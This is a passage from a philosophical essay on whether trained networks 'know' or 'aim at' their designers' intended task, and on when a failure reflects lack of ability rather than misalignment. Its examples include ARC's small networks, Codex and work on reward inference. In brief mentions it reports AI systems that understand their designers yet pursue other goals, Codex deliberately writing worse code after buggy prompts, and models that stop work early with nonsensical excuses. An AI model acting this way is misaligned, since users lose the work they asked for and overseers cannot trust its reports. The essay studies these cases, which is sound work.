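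Conciseness does count for something if a description may get some outputs wrong. The usual way to keep this honest is to make the description pay for its exceptions, by adding the length of a list of exceptions to the length of the rule. For the larger network, the rule "pick the second-largest number" has exceptions on 4.7% of lists. Recording whether each answer is an exception, and which of the nine wrong positions the network chose if it is, takes on average

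$$0.047\log_2\frac{1}{0.047} + 0.953\log_2\frac{1}{0.953} + 0.047\log_2 9 \approx 0.42 \text{ bits per list}$$

For 1,000 lists this comes to about 420 bits, plus the one-sentence rule. Storing 432 weights at 16 bits each takes 6,912 bits, so the intended task gives a much shorter account of the 1,000 answers. That account is also shorter than one based on the shortcut that ignores the last entry, which would have at least three times as many exceptions.

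Beyond about 16,000 lists, the intended task no longer gives a shorter description than the weights. Its exceptions alone take more bits than the weights, which need no exceptions (assuming that 16 bits per weight are precise enough). In the two-number network, the exceptions take only about 15 bits for every 13,000 pairs. Stating the tilt in both regions might take 25 bits, so the tilted description becomes shorter somewhere above 20,000 pairs. The more of a network's behaviour an observer sees, the worse the intended task does by this measure. The observer could decide in advance to allow an error rate of 5%, but the outputs don't determine what rate to allow.

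This accounting also compares only rules for producing answers. It can show that the network roughly follows the rule for the second-largest number, but not whether the network pursues that number, tries to avoid it and perversely fails, or runs the rule with no reward, because those three descriptions have the same exceptions and nearly the same length. For a network this small, roughly following a rule may be most of what "aiming" can mean, but that still leaves the status of the exceptions undecided.

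A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for a simple reward together with a planner that is effective at pursuing it. This excludes the minimising planner and the one that ignores its reward, but it can still select the wrong simple reward. The commenter soon added that it tends to pick out intermediate goals. For example, a reward for choosing any position except that of the largest number is as simple as the intended reward, and the network gets it at least as often. However, random guessing would get that reward 90% of the time, but would find the second-largest number only 10% of the time. If effectiveness means doing much better than chance, the commenter's method therefore picks the intended task. But it does so by assuming that the network is good at what it is trying to do, which the outputs alone don't establish.

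### What outside information costs

People distinguish incompetence from bad intentions every day, and they often agree on which they are seeing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his is stronger. She calls, matching his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this game, but both lead her to call.

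In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that we can learn what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she glimpses Bob's cards, only because we already assume that she plans the way humans do. An agent could want Bob's affection and still act in every situation like someone who wants money, though it wouldn't be recognisably human. He calls the problem of learning people's values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", since a machine could use the assumptions that people already make about each other.

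A reader called Veedrac thought that Armstrong was making preferences too much a matter of interpretation. Veedrac argued that we could number temperatures so that hotter things get lower numbers, but some things would still be hotter than others. Likewise, people really do prefer a happy life to agony, even if many mathematical functions could represent that preference. Armstrong answered in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that observers read preferences into an agent, and that people interpret each other similarly because they share the same instincts for empathy. Veedrac has a point about creatures with feelings, because a description of their preferences can be right or wrong about those feelings as well as about behaviour. It is much less clear what a description of a network with 432 weights could be right or wrong about besides its behaviour, and instincts for empathy don't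 help us interpret the network either.

Working out what such a network is aiming at requires other assumptions. One option is to consider only ten candidate tasks, from "pick the largest number" to "pick the tenth-largest". The outputs then overwhelmingly favour "pick the second-largest". But this assumption rules out every shortcut and every tilted comparison before anyone looks at the answers.

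Another option, the common assumption that an agent does what it wants apart from random slips, fits the network badly because the network gives the same wrong answer to the same list every time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods based on this assumption mistake consistent errors for preferences. A comment on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* suggests that an alien without a good model of human irrationality might make the same mistake, seeing people pass up profitable trades and concluding that they don't want to be rich.

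One could also assume that the network's errors come from limited precision. This assumption fits the two-number network, which errs only on near ties, and it leads to the near-miss description. But the tilted description predicts errors in exactly the same places, so the pattern of errors can't confirm the assumption.

Training large models on human judgements involves the same dependence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result among the difficulties of inferring rewards from demonstrations, as part of its case for learning from interactive feedback. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) that inferring a reward from people's stated preferences also requires a model of how people form them, and that a poor model risks a poor estimate of the reward.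 They tested whether the people giving feedback could be influenced to match the model more closely. This approach can make an assumption more accurate, but only someone who can influence the agent before observing it can use it.

The training record is the most obvious outside information about what a trained network is aiming at. If we assume that a network aims at whatever its training rewarded, then the errors of both second-argmax networks are near misses, and the CoinRun agent was aiming at the coin but ran past it for lack of skill. This assumption answers the question for every network, but only by making objective failures of that kind impossible.

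## What would count as knowing what the designers want?

People who say that a model knows what its designers want may mean that it represents the intended task, is disposed to pursue it, or can compute the right answers. Someone who knows what an employer wants often has all three, so everyday speech rarely separates them. A model can have any one of them without the others.

Here, a model represents a task if one of its states stands for the task and has a use besides carrying it out, such as describing the task or checking someone else's answer. Without the second condition, every working machine would represent whatever it does. A model is disposed to pursue a task if it tends to give the outputs the task calls for and keeps doing so when the inputs change. It is able to compute the task if it can work out the right answers, even if it outputs something else.

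### Understanding a wish without granting it

Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013) is about a machine that could represent what people want without pursuing it. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil their values, and the result is a disaster. Bensinger was answering people who thought this impossible, such as Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine would be too confused about the world to become powerful if it couldn't tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip.

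Bensinger agrees that the machine would understand the wish, perhaps better than the person who made it. But that understanding is part of its model of the world, while its actions depend on its utility function. This function is a ranking of outcomes that goes back to what programmers wrote before the machine was clever, and finding out what they meant doesn't change it. A commenter on *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes a similar view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the machine would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake, but would act no differently.

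Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of telling the machine to do what its programmers mean, because they must write that instruction in code too, for an early version of the machine that can't yet work out what they mean. By the time a later version can, it is already acting on whatever goal the early code gave it.

A wish can also go wrong when the device granting it understands nothing. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is an imaginary device that resets time until the future scores well on a function. The function gives a huge negative value to any future where the user presses a Regret Button. A burning beam then kills the user before they can reach the button, and that future scores very high. Nothing in the Pump represents what the user meant, whereas Bensinger's genie could have explained in advance why the user would hate the result.

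Bensinger's machine has a goal that starts out as a separate piece of code, as the planning robots do but a trained network does not. The essay therefore shows that one kind of machine can know what its designers want without pursuing it, but leaves open whether this happens in a trained model.

The table gives an example of each combination. Apart from the genie's row, the task is to find the second-largest number in a list.

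| Represents the task | Pursues it | Can compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | A person who finds the second-largest of three numbers on request |
| yes | yes | no | The same person trying to do it after hearing a thousand numbers read aloud |
| yes | no | yes | Bensinger's genie, which understands the wish and could grant it |
| yes | no | no | A pupil who understands the question, can't answer it and writes a joke instead |
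| no | yes | yes | ARC's hand-built network for two numbers, which is always right |
| no | yes | no | ARC's trained network for two numbers on a near tie, if its wrong answer is a near miss |
| no | no | yes | The hand-built network with the signs of its output weights reversed, so that it picks the larger number |
| no | no | no | A network that finds the largest number and outputs the next position |

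The network with reversed signs still computes the difference between its two numbers, so it is one change of sign away from the right answer. The last four rows also assume that a network's arithmetic doesn't by itself amount to knowledge of the task. Philosophers disagree about such assumptions.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argued that an action can be intelligent without being guided by the thought of a relevant truth. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Another maxim about when to apply the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that one too. If applying a truth intelligently always required thinking of a further truth first, nobody could ever act intelligently.

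Ryle concludes, "Knowing a rule is knowing how." People show that they know a rule by acting in accordance with it, and a pupil may argue well without ever having heard of formal logic. Acting intelligently doesn't require a separate act of thought.

By this standard, the network with 432 weights has some claim to know how to find the second-largest number, even though no state in it stands for the task. Dennett, in *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, credits Alan Turing with the similar idea that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is. But Ryle also expects people who know a rule to detect and correct mistakes, which the network can't do. Ryle's account also doesn't support the claim that the network knows the right answer to a list it gets wrong, since that knowledge would have to show in its performance.

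Ryle argues that knowing truths implicitly doesn't explain why anyone performs well, because a fool could know all the same truths implicitly and still perform foolishly. He treats the appeal to implicit knowledge as an evasion, and the same objection applies to saying that the network still knows the rule "implicitly".

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's view and hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Snowdon took the same side in a paper for a 2003 meeting of the society that Ryle had addressed. Their view is attractive in the case of a pianist with two broken arms, who seems to know how to play although she can't. She can still teach the piece or hear a wrong note in a recording. A damaged network has nothing comparable. If the coefficients in the two-number network are nearly equal and we change them to 2 and 1, no other part of the network preserves the old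 comparison.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it. Few people can easily follow a sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", although it breaks no rule of English. Chomsky attributes the difficulty to memory, because the listener has to keep track of two unfinished clauses while starting a third. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also has three clauses, but none interrupts another, so a device with limited memory could process such a chain at any length.

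Together, the rules of grammar and a limit on memory predict which sentences people will have trouble understanding. When pencil and paper make up for the limited memory, a reader can work out a hard sentence by the same rules as an easy one. This is good evidence that the reader knew the rules all along.

A similar aid seems to help ARC's two-number network. If $a_0$ is very slightly larger than the other coefficient, the network gets (1.0000, 1.0002) wrong. Subtracting 0.9999 from both numbers gives (0.0001, 0.0003). The smaller number is still in position 0, but the network now gets the answer right because one number is three times the other. This could be taken as evidence that the network can compare numbers and only lacks precision.

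But the tilted description, on which the network's task is to compare $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, predicts the same improvement. The person who subtracts 0.9999 also has to know that this doesn't change the order of the numbers, and that knowledge isn't in the network. Chomsky can describe a speaker's grammar separately from the speaker's memory, but in the network the same two coefficients produce both the comparison and the error.

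ARC described five of the larger network's neurons by rounding their weights to whole numbers. This makes the network look more promising, because we could call the rounded version its competence and attribute some of its errors to the departures from whole numbers. However, no part of the network stores the whole numbers as a standard for its actual weights.

On Chomsky's account, the network's inability to state a rule doesn't count against it, because speakers are mostly unaware of the rules they have mastered and their reports about them may be wrong. But the network lacks any division between a rule and the conditions that interfere with its use.

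### What makes an output an error

A standard of correctness might also come from outside the machine. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Quarters put it into a certain physical state, but so do some worthless metal slugs. Accepting a slug counts as an error only because the people who make and own the machine want quarters. Suppose a drinks company in Panama then chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas, which vending machines can't distinguish from American quarters. Accepting an American quarter now counts as an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

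On this view, ARC's network is "about" the second-largest number because ARC wanted a network that finds it. The designers' intention gives the network's outputs their meaning, but the network doesn't contain that intention, just as the drinks machine doesn't contain a map of Panama.

Dennett interprets machines, animals and people by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, attributing beliefs and goals to it, and predicting that it will do what serves those goals. The stance is useful for a chess program, whose next move is much easier to predict from the goal of winning than from its code. It adds very little for the second-argmax network, because we can predict nothing more from "it wants the second-largest number and believes that this is in position 2" than from "it usually outputs the position of the second-largest number".

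Teleological theories of content base the standard on a system's history, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the system. Ruth Millikan argues that selection gives a device a proper function. Evolution kept hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is their function. A state that evolution kept because it tracked predators is about predators, and when something else sets it off, the device has malfunctioned.

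If training counts as selection, these theories favour one of the two descriptions that fit all of the small network's outputs. Since training pushed the coefficients together, the function of the comparison is to track which number is smaller, and the slight tilt is a malfunction. The theories can't settle whether the network's function is to find the smallest number or the second-largest, because the training would have been identical either way.

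Fred Dretske drew a sharper line between machines and organisms. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit doesn't indicate that anyone is at the door, even though it is supposed to. People gave the bell that function. Dretske wanted a kind of function that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and he found it in learning. In a letter to Dennett, he wrote that an artifact could acquire meaning of its own but couldn't have it when it was first made.

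Dretske's view oddly implies that the states of ARC's trained two-number network could have a meaning of their own, but those of the hand-built network, which never errs, could not. Dretske might answer that programmers chose the loss and the right answers, so training only passes on a function they assigned.

### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at flies, but also at lead pellets that an experimenter tosses past them. If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", the pellet has caused an error, but if it means "small dark moving thing", the signal is correct. It is also correct if it means "fly or pellet", and we can explain away every error the frog makes by adding alternatives in this way. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

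The hypothetical network that picks the position to the right of the largest number raises the same problem. On (9, 1, 5) it outputs position 1. This output is wrong if it means "the second-largest number is here", but correct if it means "the number after the largest is here". So whether a shortcut is a failed attempt at the intended task or an attempt at a different one depends on what the output means, and each reply to Fodor's problem gives a different way to decide.

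Millikan looks at what the signal did for the frog's ancestors. Snapping at dark specks helped them survive only when the specks were food, so the signal means something like "fly". By the same reasoning, stepping to the right lowered the loss only when the second-largest number was there, so the network's output means "second-largest" and is wrong on (9, 1, 5). On this approach, every shortcut is a malfunctioning attempt to do whatever training rewarded.

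Fodor objected that selection doesn't favour one description over another when the things they describe occur together. As long as the specks around frogs are flies, catching specks and catching flies feed a frog equally well. His own answer was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Responding to a pellet would be an error if pellets set off the signal only because flies do, and flies would still set it off if pellets stopped doing so. But flies seem to set off the signal by being small, dark and moving, which suggests that responding to a pellet isn't an error. Likewise, the second-largest number affects the shortcut network's answer only by coming after the largest.

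Dretske hoped that a learning period would settle what a signal means, so that later departures from it would count as errors. Fodor wondered whether the learning period has a clear end. For a trained network it more or less does, since a programmer stops the training at a definite step and the weights no longer change. But knowing when the network stopped learning doesn't tell us which of two rules it had learned by then.

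Dennett thinks there may be nothing further to find, because when two interpretations of a device's function are both well supported, there is no fact about which is correct. But he defends generous interpretations where they make sense of a design. Many animals, from fish to humans, have neural hardware that detects patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before people built churches and bridges, such a pattern usually meant another animal was facing the viewer, so Dennett reads the signal as roughly "someone is looking at you". The detector uses a shortcut, but a fish that waited for better evidence might not escape. By this reasoning, a shortcut can be a sensible way of doing the intended task if speed matters and false alarms do little harm.

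The problem also affects single neurons. In ARC's larger network, neurons 2 and 4 together hold a running maximum that can't fall below zero. We can say that they represent the largest number so far and sometimes misrepresent it, or that they correctly represent the larger of that number and zero. The two readings differ on half of all lists after the first number, but on only one in 1,024 after the tenth. On either reading, the neurons represent something about the list, but not that the task is to find its second-largest number.

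### What a language model adds

A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. It does this because the chicks in those eggs would compete with it for food, but Dennett says that the cuckoo surely has no inkling of this reason. Similarly, ARC worked out why the leave-one-out maximums in its network help to find the second-largest number, but nothing in the network represents that reason.

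A large language model can state the reason and the task in words. ARC remarks that such models can easily perform the tasks in *AlgZoo*. Suppose one is reliable on lists of ten numbers but often gives the wrong position for a list of a thousand. We could then meaningfully say that it knows what we want but can't do it. Even when it gets the long list wrong, it can still define "second-largest", answer correctly for (3, 9, 5) and explain why 9 would be wrong.

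The model could even describe a way around its weakness. It could split the thousand numbers into 100 groups of ten and keep the two largest from each group, which leaves 200 numbers. Repeating this leaves 40 and then 8, and the model picks the second-largest of the 8. The method needs 125 short lists, and it works because the second-largest number overall is always one of the two largest in its group. Here the model could supply the understanding of the task, whereas a person has to supply it when improving the small network's answer by subtracting 0.9999.

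Other uses of the rule also narrow down what the model represents. For example, "smallest" and "second-largest" pick out the same number in (3, 5), but a language model can state that they would pick out different numbers if the list also included a 9. Such evidence gives some protection against the disjunction problem, because an interpretation has to fit the model's statements and behavior across many lists.

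Failing on long lists doesn't rule out knowing the rule, because the rule applies to lists of any length and no person or machine can process every length. *How many multiplications can we do?* argues similarly about arithmetic that our abilities are not infinite in any plausible sense, so they can't account for the unlimited reach of the rules we know.

Some philosophers would deny that the model knows anything at all. Dennett imagines a computerised encyclopedia that answers typed questions. He opposes the view, which he attributes to John Searle, Fodor and others, that its answers mean something only because people use it as a tool. Even on that view, the contrast with the small network would remain. An encyclopedia can have a correct article on chess and come with a chess program that plays badly, and nobody would confuse the two. Dennett would treat the difference as one of degree. He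 thinks that if a robot could report on its own states, its reports would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about what those states mean, and he points out that the drinks machine can't make such reports.

### Reciting the rule

Ryle's stupid chess player can also recite rules, so a language model's statement of the task may not show that it understands anything. The model's training text may contain thousands of definitions of "second-largest", and repeating one could be a verbal habit, like reciting the multiplication table by rote.

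This is a good objection to a model that can only recite the rule, but the model imagined here also applies it correctly to short lists, which is the kind of evidence Ryle asked for. The model resembles a chess player who is good at endgames, when few pieces are left, but loses track on a full board. Ryle could reply that this player knows how to play endgames but not whole games, and has no further knowledge of chess. The method with 125 short lists wouldn't impress Ryle either, because he counts following instructions as an intellectual operation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, and the model could follow its own instructions intelligently or stupidly.

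But even the stupid player in Ryle's example presumably knows what winning is. He can't apply the advice on how to win, yet he recognises checkmate when he sees it. If he didn't, he would just be moving pieces rather than playing chess badly. Recognising checkmate is also a skill, so Ryle may be right that all such knowledge rests on knowing how. But it is a much easier skill than winning, and a player who loses every game can still have it.

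The second-argmax task has a similar but smaller gap. Checking an answer fully means confirming that exactly one number in the list is larger, which takes almost as much work as finding the answer, so a model that fails on a thousand numbers may also fail to check its answer. But if someone points to two numbers larger than the one it chose, two comparisons are enough to show that it was wrong. A language model can take in this correction, but the small network has no input for it.

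We could test whether the model's statement of the rule is more than a habit by changing the task and seeing if its answers change to match. For example, we could ask for the third-largest number or the second-longest word in a sentence, and have the model state the new rule before applying it. If it states each rule fluently but still picks the second-largest number, its statements have little to do with its performance. If its answers follow the new rules on short inputs, its statements and its performance probably draw on the same knowledge.

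A model may know the task without knowing that its designers want it. A language model can represent "find the second-largest number" and "find the number that follows the largest in the list" equally well. If its training rewarded answers that fit both, it could describe each task accurately and still be unable to tell which one its designers wanted.

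## When does lack of ability explain a failure?

A language model that does the wrong one of two tasks has an excuse if it cannot tell which one its designers want, or if it can tell but cannot do the right one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) defines misalignment to exclude both cases. The paper introduced Codex, OpenAI's code-writing models, which have up to 12 billion weights.

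They define a model as intent-misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. A model that fails only because it lacks the ability is "just incompetent".

"Capable" includes abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Chen and colleagues give two ways to establish that a model has such an ability. The first is elicitation, which means getting the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on much less data than its original training used, by editing its weights directly ("model surgery"), or by some other technique that draws on abilities the model already has. The second is to infer the ability from the model's success at another task that is impossible without it. This inference depends on how the model gets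 its answers. Adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits, for example, but a model that had memorised a table of three-digit sums would not need to.

These conditions are sufficient for misalignment, but a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. A failed attempt to elicit an ability also doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

### The buggy-prompt experiment

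Chen and colleagues applied the definition to Codex with 158 short programming problems, each with tests that check whether a program works. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. They gave Codex each of the 158 problems in three ways: after three other problems with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. In some runs they also told Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

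Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

These models are now outdated. The largest one solved only 28.8% of the paper's main test problems at the first attempt, and its response to buggy prompts is not evidence of how current models behave. The design is still useful because the examples never included the problem that Codex was about to solve, so the correct ones could not have given away the answer. If Codex wrote better code after seeing them, it was already able to do so.

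Buggy examples might be so unfamiliar that they confuse the model and leave it unable to write good code after seeing them. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because the public code that Codex learned from is full of such bugs. Their argument is weaker on the other half of the definition, which is whether Codex could distinguish users who want correct code from users who don't. They didn't test this, but assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction.

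Other Codex errors look more like incompetence. Given four variables and asked to add 3 to one, subtract 4 from two others and return the product of all four, Codex left out one of the subtractions and multiplied only two of the numbers. On problems that chained simple steps together, each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. It is hard to think of another task that these wrong programs would carry out well.

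The definition is hard to apply to the networks that look for the second-largest number. Their users always want the same thing, so there are no situations to distinguish. We could instead take A to be "output position 1" and B to be "output position 2". But then telling the two kinds of situation apart is the same as finding the second-largest number, so the only condition left in the definition is whether the network can do the task.

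### Four meanings of "can"

Someone who claims that a network can find the second-largest number may mean any of four things:

- Some setting of the weights in a network of this design would do it.
- Training would find such a setting.
- The weights that the network has now do it.
- These weights would do it after a little more training.

ARC's exact hand-built network shows that the design is sufficient for lists of two numbers. For lists of ten, the hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one only 16. A network with 22 neurons can compute anything that one with 16 can, since six neurons can stay idle, but the smaller network may not be able to compute everything the larger one can. We know only that some setting of the smaller network's weights reaches 95.3% accuracy, because training found one. Better weights might avoid the remaining errors, or a network of that size may be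 unable to avoid most of them.

What training finds depends on the training program. Training did not find the exact network for two numbers, but doing so would have reduced the loss very little. On (1.0000, 1.0002), even the exact hand-built network gives each position a probability of almost exactly one half, for a loss of about 0.69. A slightly tilted network of the same scale has about the same loss there. A different loss function, a longer run or other starting weights might produce a different network. ARC has released five more networks of the 432-weight design, trained from different random seeds. The spread of their accuracies would be a fair measure of what this kind of training finds, but not of what the design allows.

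The third meaning, what these weights can do now, is useless if taken strictly, though it seems the most natural. Once we fix the weights and the list, only one output is possible, so every mistake is an inability, including those of the hypothetical network that finds the largest number and steps to the right. To distinguish what a model can do from what it does, we have to let something vary.

A language model's prompt can vary, and so can its random choices among likely next words. On one test problem, Codex had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, which gives it about a 39% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues report that Codex solved 28.8% of the whole test set with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Whether Codex "could" solve many of these problems depends on how many attempts we allow. ARC's networks, by contrast, make no random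 choices, and their only prompt is the list.

The fourth meaning allows the weights to change slightly. In the two-number network, we can work out what change would be enough. After rescaling, its hidden values $u$ and $v$ follow the rules

$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - pu + qv),\qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(ru - sv - x)$$

and the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is $\Delta = Bv - Au$, where all six letters stand for positive numbers. (In the hand-built network, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are 1, and $A$ and $B$ are 2.) Following two close numbers through both steps gives

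$$\Delta = (Ap + Br)\,x_0 - (A + B)\,x_1 \quad\text{if both are positive,}$$

$$\Delta = (Aq + Bs)\,x_0 - (A + B)\,x_1 \quad\text{if both are negative.}$$

The network makes no errors if the two coefficients in each line match. Since $p$ appears only in the first line and $q$ only in the second, we can make both pairs match by adjusting $p$ and $q$ very slightly. Changing these two of the ten weights therefore makes the trained network exact, apart from rounding.

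The network's design allows it to get the pair (1.0000, 1.0002) right. These weights get it wrong, but slightly different weights would not. Lack of ability therefore explains the error in the third sense but not in the first or the fourth. ARC's analysis of the larger network is too incomplete to identify a similar repair.

### Succeeding if it tries

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt one of the main ideas in philosophy about what it takes for a person to be able to do something. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They are interested in general abilities, such as being able to hit a home run, rather than being able to hit one on the next pitch. By "model" they mean the design and its current weights. They count prompts, the method of choosing words and most of the surrounding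 software as background conditions, like the lighting when someone inspects vases. The model needs to succeed reliably in only some such conditions.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that outputs random text will occasionally produce a correct proof, and a network that always answers "position 2" is right about (3, 9, 5). For the same reason, saying that a network can give the right answer for one particular list means little. A few training steps on that list alone would probably correct the answer, perhaps while making many others wrong. If that were enough for ability, almost no error would count as a failure of ability.

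The condition about trying excludes coincidence. Suppose a user tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose counting an output as an attempt at a task only if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. A model that is adding should change its answer if we replace 23 with 24, but not if we replace "+" with "plus". An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and judges the model's ability by the rest.

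The test oddly treats the two-number network's small lack of precision as a failure to try. Suppose $a_0$ is slightly too large, so that the network wrongly answers position 1 on (1.0000, 1.0002). If we swap the numbers, the right answer changes from position 0 to position 1, but the network answers 1 again. Its output didn't change when it should have, so by this test the wrong answer was not an attempt. All of this network's errors are like this, so once the evaluator discards them, the network is right on every remaining input. With only two possible answers, a network can fail an attempt only if it is wrong on both orderings.

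Harding and Sharadin present the test as only one rough way to apply their analysis. They care about whether trying to do the task best explains the output, and they allow that finding out may require looking inside the model. That is sensible, but we again have to choose between the near-miss and tilted descriptions, which was hard even with all ten weights visible.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis also has trouble with models that never try. Suppose training has made a language model so averse to hate speech that no prompt gets it to attempt any. We might want to say it has lost the ability, even though it may be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether such a claim has a definite truth value, and they mention a possible amendment requiring that the model have some action available that would complete the task. The network that steps to the right of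 the largest number is a harder case. It never tries to find the second-largest number on any list, and nothing in its weights determines what would happen if it did. We therefore can't tell whether it fails for lack of ability by asking whether it would succeed if it tried. In practice, we would have to change the network and see how much change it needed to succeed.

### When elicitation becomes teaching

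Any method that changes a model might add an ability instead of revealing one. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, so its success is only indirect evidence of what the original could do. The evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning was light.

Fine-tuning can give a model a new ability rather than elicit a hidden one, as Codex shows. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT language models on 159 gigabytes of Python code. GPT models solved almost none of the test problems, while Codex solved 28.8%. Fine-tuning the 12-billion-weight model took about as much computing as its original training. Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from a trained language model gave no better results than starting from scratch, though training converged faster. If a model does equally well without the earlier training, the Python code supplied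 the ability.

The same check is useful for prompts and other methods that leave the weights alone. Suppose we run the trained two-number network twice, once on $(x_0, x_1)$ and once on $(x_1, x_0)$, and subtract the second $\Delta$ from the first. On near ties this gives

$$(a_0x_0 - a_1x_1) - (a_0x_1 - a_1x_0) = (a_0 + a_1)(x_0 - x_1)$$

The tilt has disappeared, and the sign is always right. On all other pairs, the two runs already give the same answer about which number is smaller. The combined procedure makes no errors, although no weight has changed. This may seem to show that the network could compare numbers perfectly all along.

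The procedure also works perfectly on a device that ignores its second number and returns $\Delta = x_0$. The device returns 3 on (3, 5) and 5 on (5, 3), and the difference, −2, correctly picks out position 0. But the device never compares the two numbers; we do that when we subtract its outputs. Success with an elicitation method is evidence of an ability only if the method would fail on a model that lacks the ability.

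By that standard, the repair to $p$ and $q$ is somewhat better evidence. The same method can make some badly tilted networks exact, but it has to move the weights much further. This network needed only a small change because training had already made the coefficients nearly equal. The size of the change measures how close the network was to being exact, but there is no natural threshold at which a close network counts as able.

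The amount of fine-tuning data is a reasonable guide to whether a large model already had an ability. A model with 12 billion 16-bit weights holds 192 billion bits, while a thousand programs of a thousand characters each contain at most 8 million. If fine-tuning on those programs makes the model much better at programming, most of the skill must have been there already. Simple rules are an exception because they take few bits to state. For example, one paragraph in a prompt can teach a language model an invented card game.

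The same guide fails for a network with 432 weights, which hold only 6,912 bits. The right answer for a list of ten is one of ten positions, or about 3.3 bits, so the answers to roughly 2,100 lists contain as many bits as the whole network. If the original training used a million lists, fine-tuning on 1% as many would supply nearly five times as many bits as the weights can hold. That would be "much less data" by the Codex definition, yet enough to teach the task from scratch. When a small network improves after a little more training, as a network for three numbers did when exact accuracy replaced the usual loss, we can't tell from the improvement alone whether it gained a new ability or already had it.

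Results on language models are easier to interpret. Training on human judgements makes models much less likely to attempt harmful tasks, but Harding and Sharadin note that a little further fine-tuning easily undoes this, which suggests that the models had the ability throughout. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (a different Chen) had AI systems devise further training to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and left general capability largely intact, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to have caused those failures. The results don't show whether the models could already avoid the failures or learned to during the further training, because the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

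A model's claims about its own limits are also poor evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems, mainly Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that stopped work early and gave nonsensical excuses. The author found it hard to tell whether the systems believed the excuses. If such a system finishes the work when simply told to continue, it was able to continue.

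### Mixed wishes and hindsight

Other things being equal, users usually prefer working code to buggy code. They may also want code that is short, easy to read and consistent with the rest of the program. Suppose a program numbers its items from one, although Python numbers them from zero, and a model writes a new function that follows the program's convention. Judged by itself, the function has an off-by-one error, but a "correct" version would break the program. A model's failure to meet one preference therefore doesn't show that it is misaligned, even if it could have met that preference.

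The definition can still work if A is the best output by the user's standards as a whole and B is any worse output. This makes the test of ability more demanding, because a model might be able to write correct code and clear code separately but not code that is both. In the Codex experiment this probably makes little difference, because each function stood alone and correcting a mistyped character doesn't make the code longer or less clear.

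Hindsight is another difficulty. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that bad outcomes alone can't establish misalignment. Nobody can observe intentions directly, so people can say after almost any harm that they never intended it. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users might have wanted exactly that. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging the system only by consequences would make it misaligned after the fact. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and he wants the alignment target fixed in advance.

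The Codex experiment meets that demand, since the tests for each problem existed before Codex wrote any code. ARC's networks partly meet it, because the training program contained the right answer to every list. But nobody fixed in advance how much precision the designers wanted, so someone who sees the network fail on (1.0000, 1.0002) can decide afterwards that they wanted an exact comparison.

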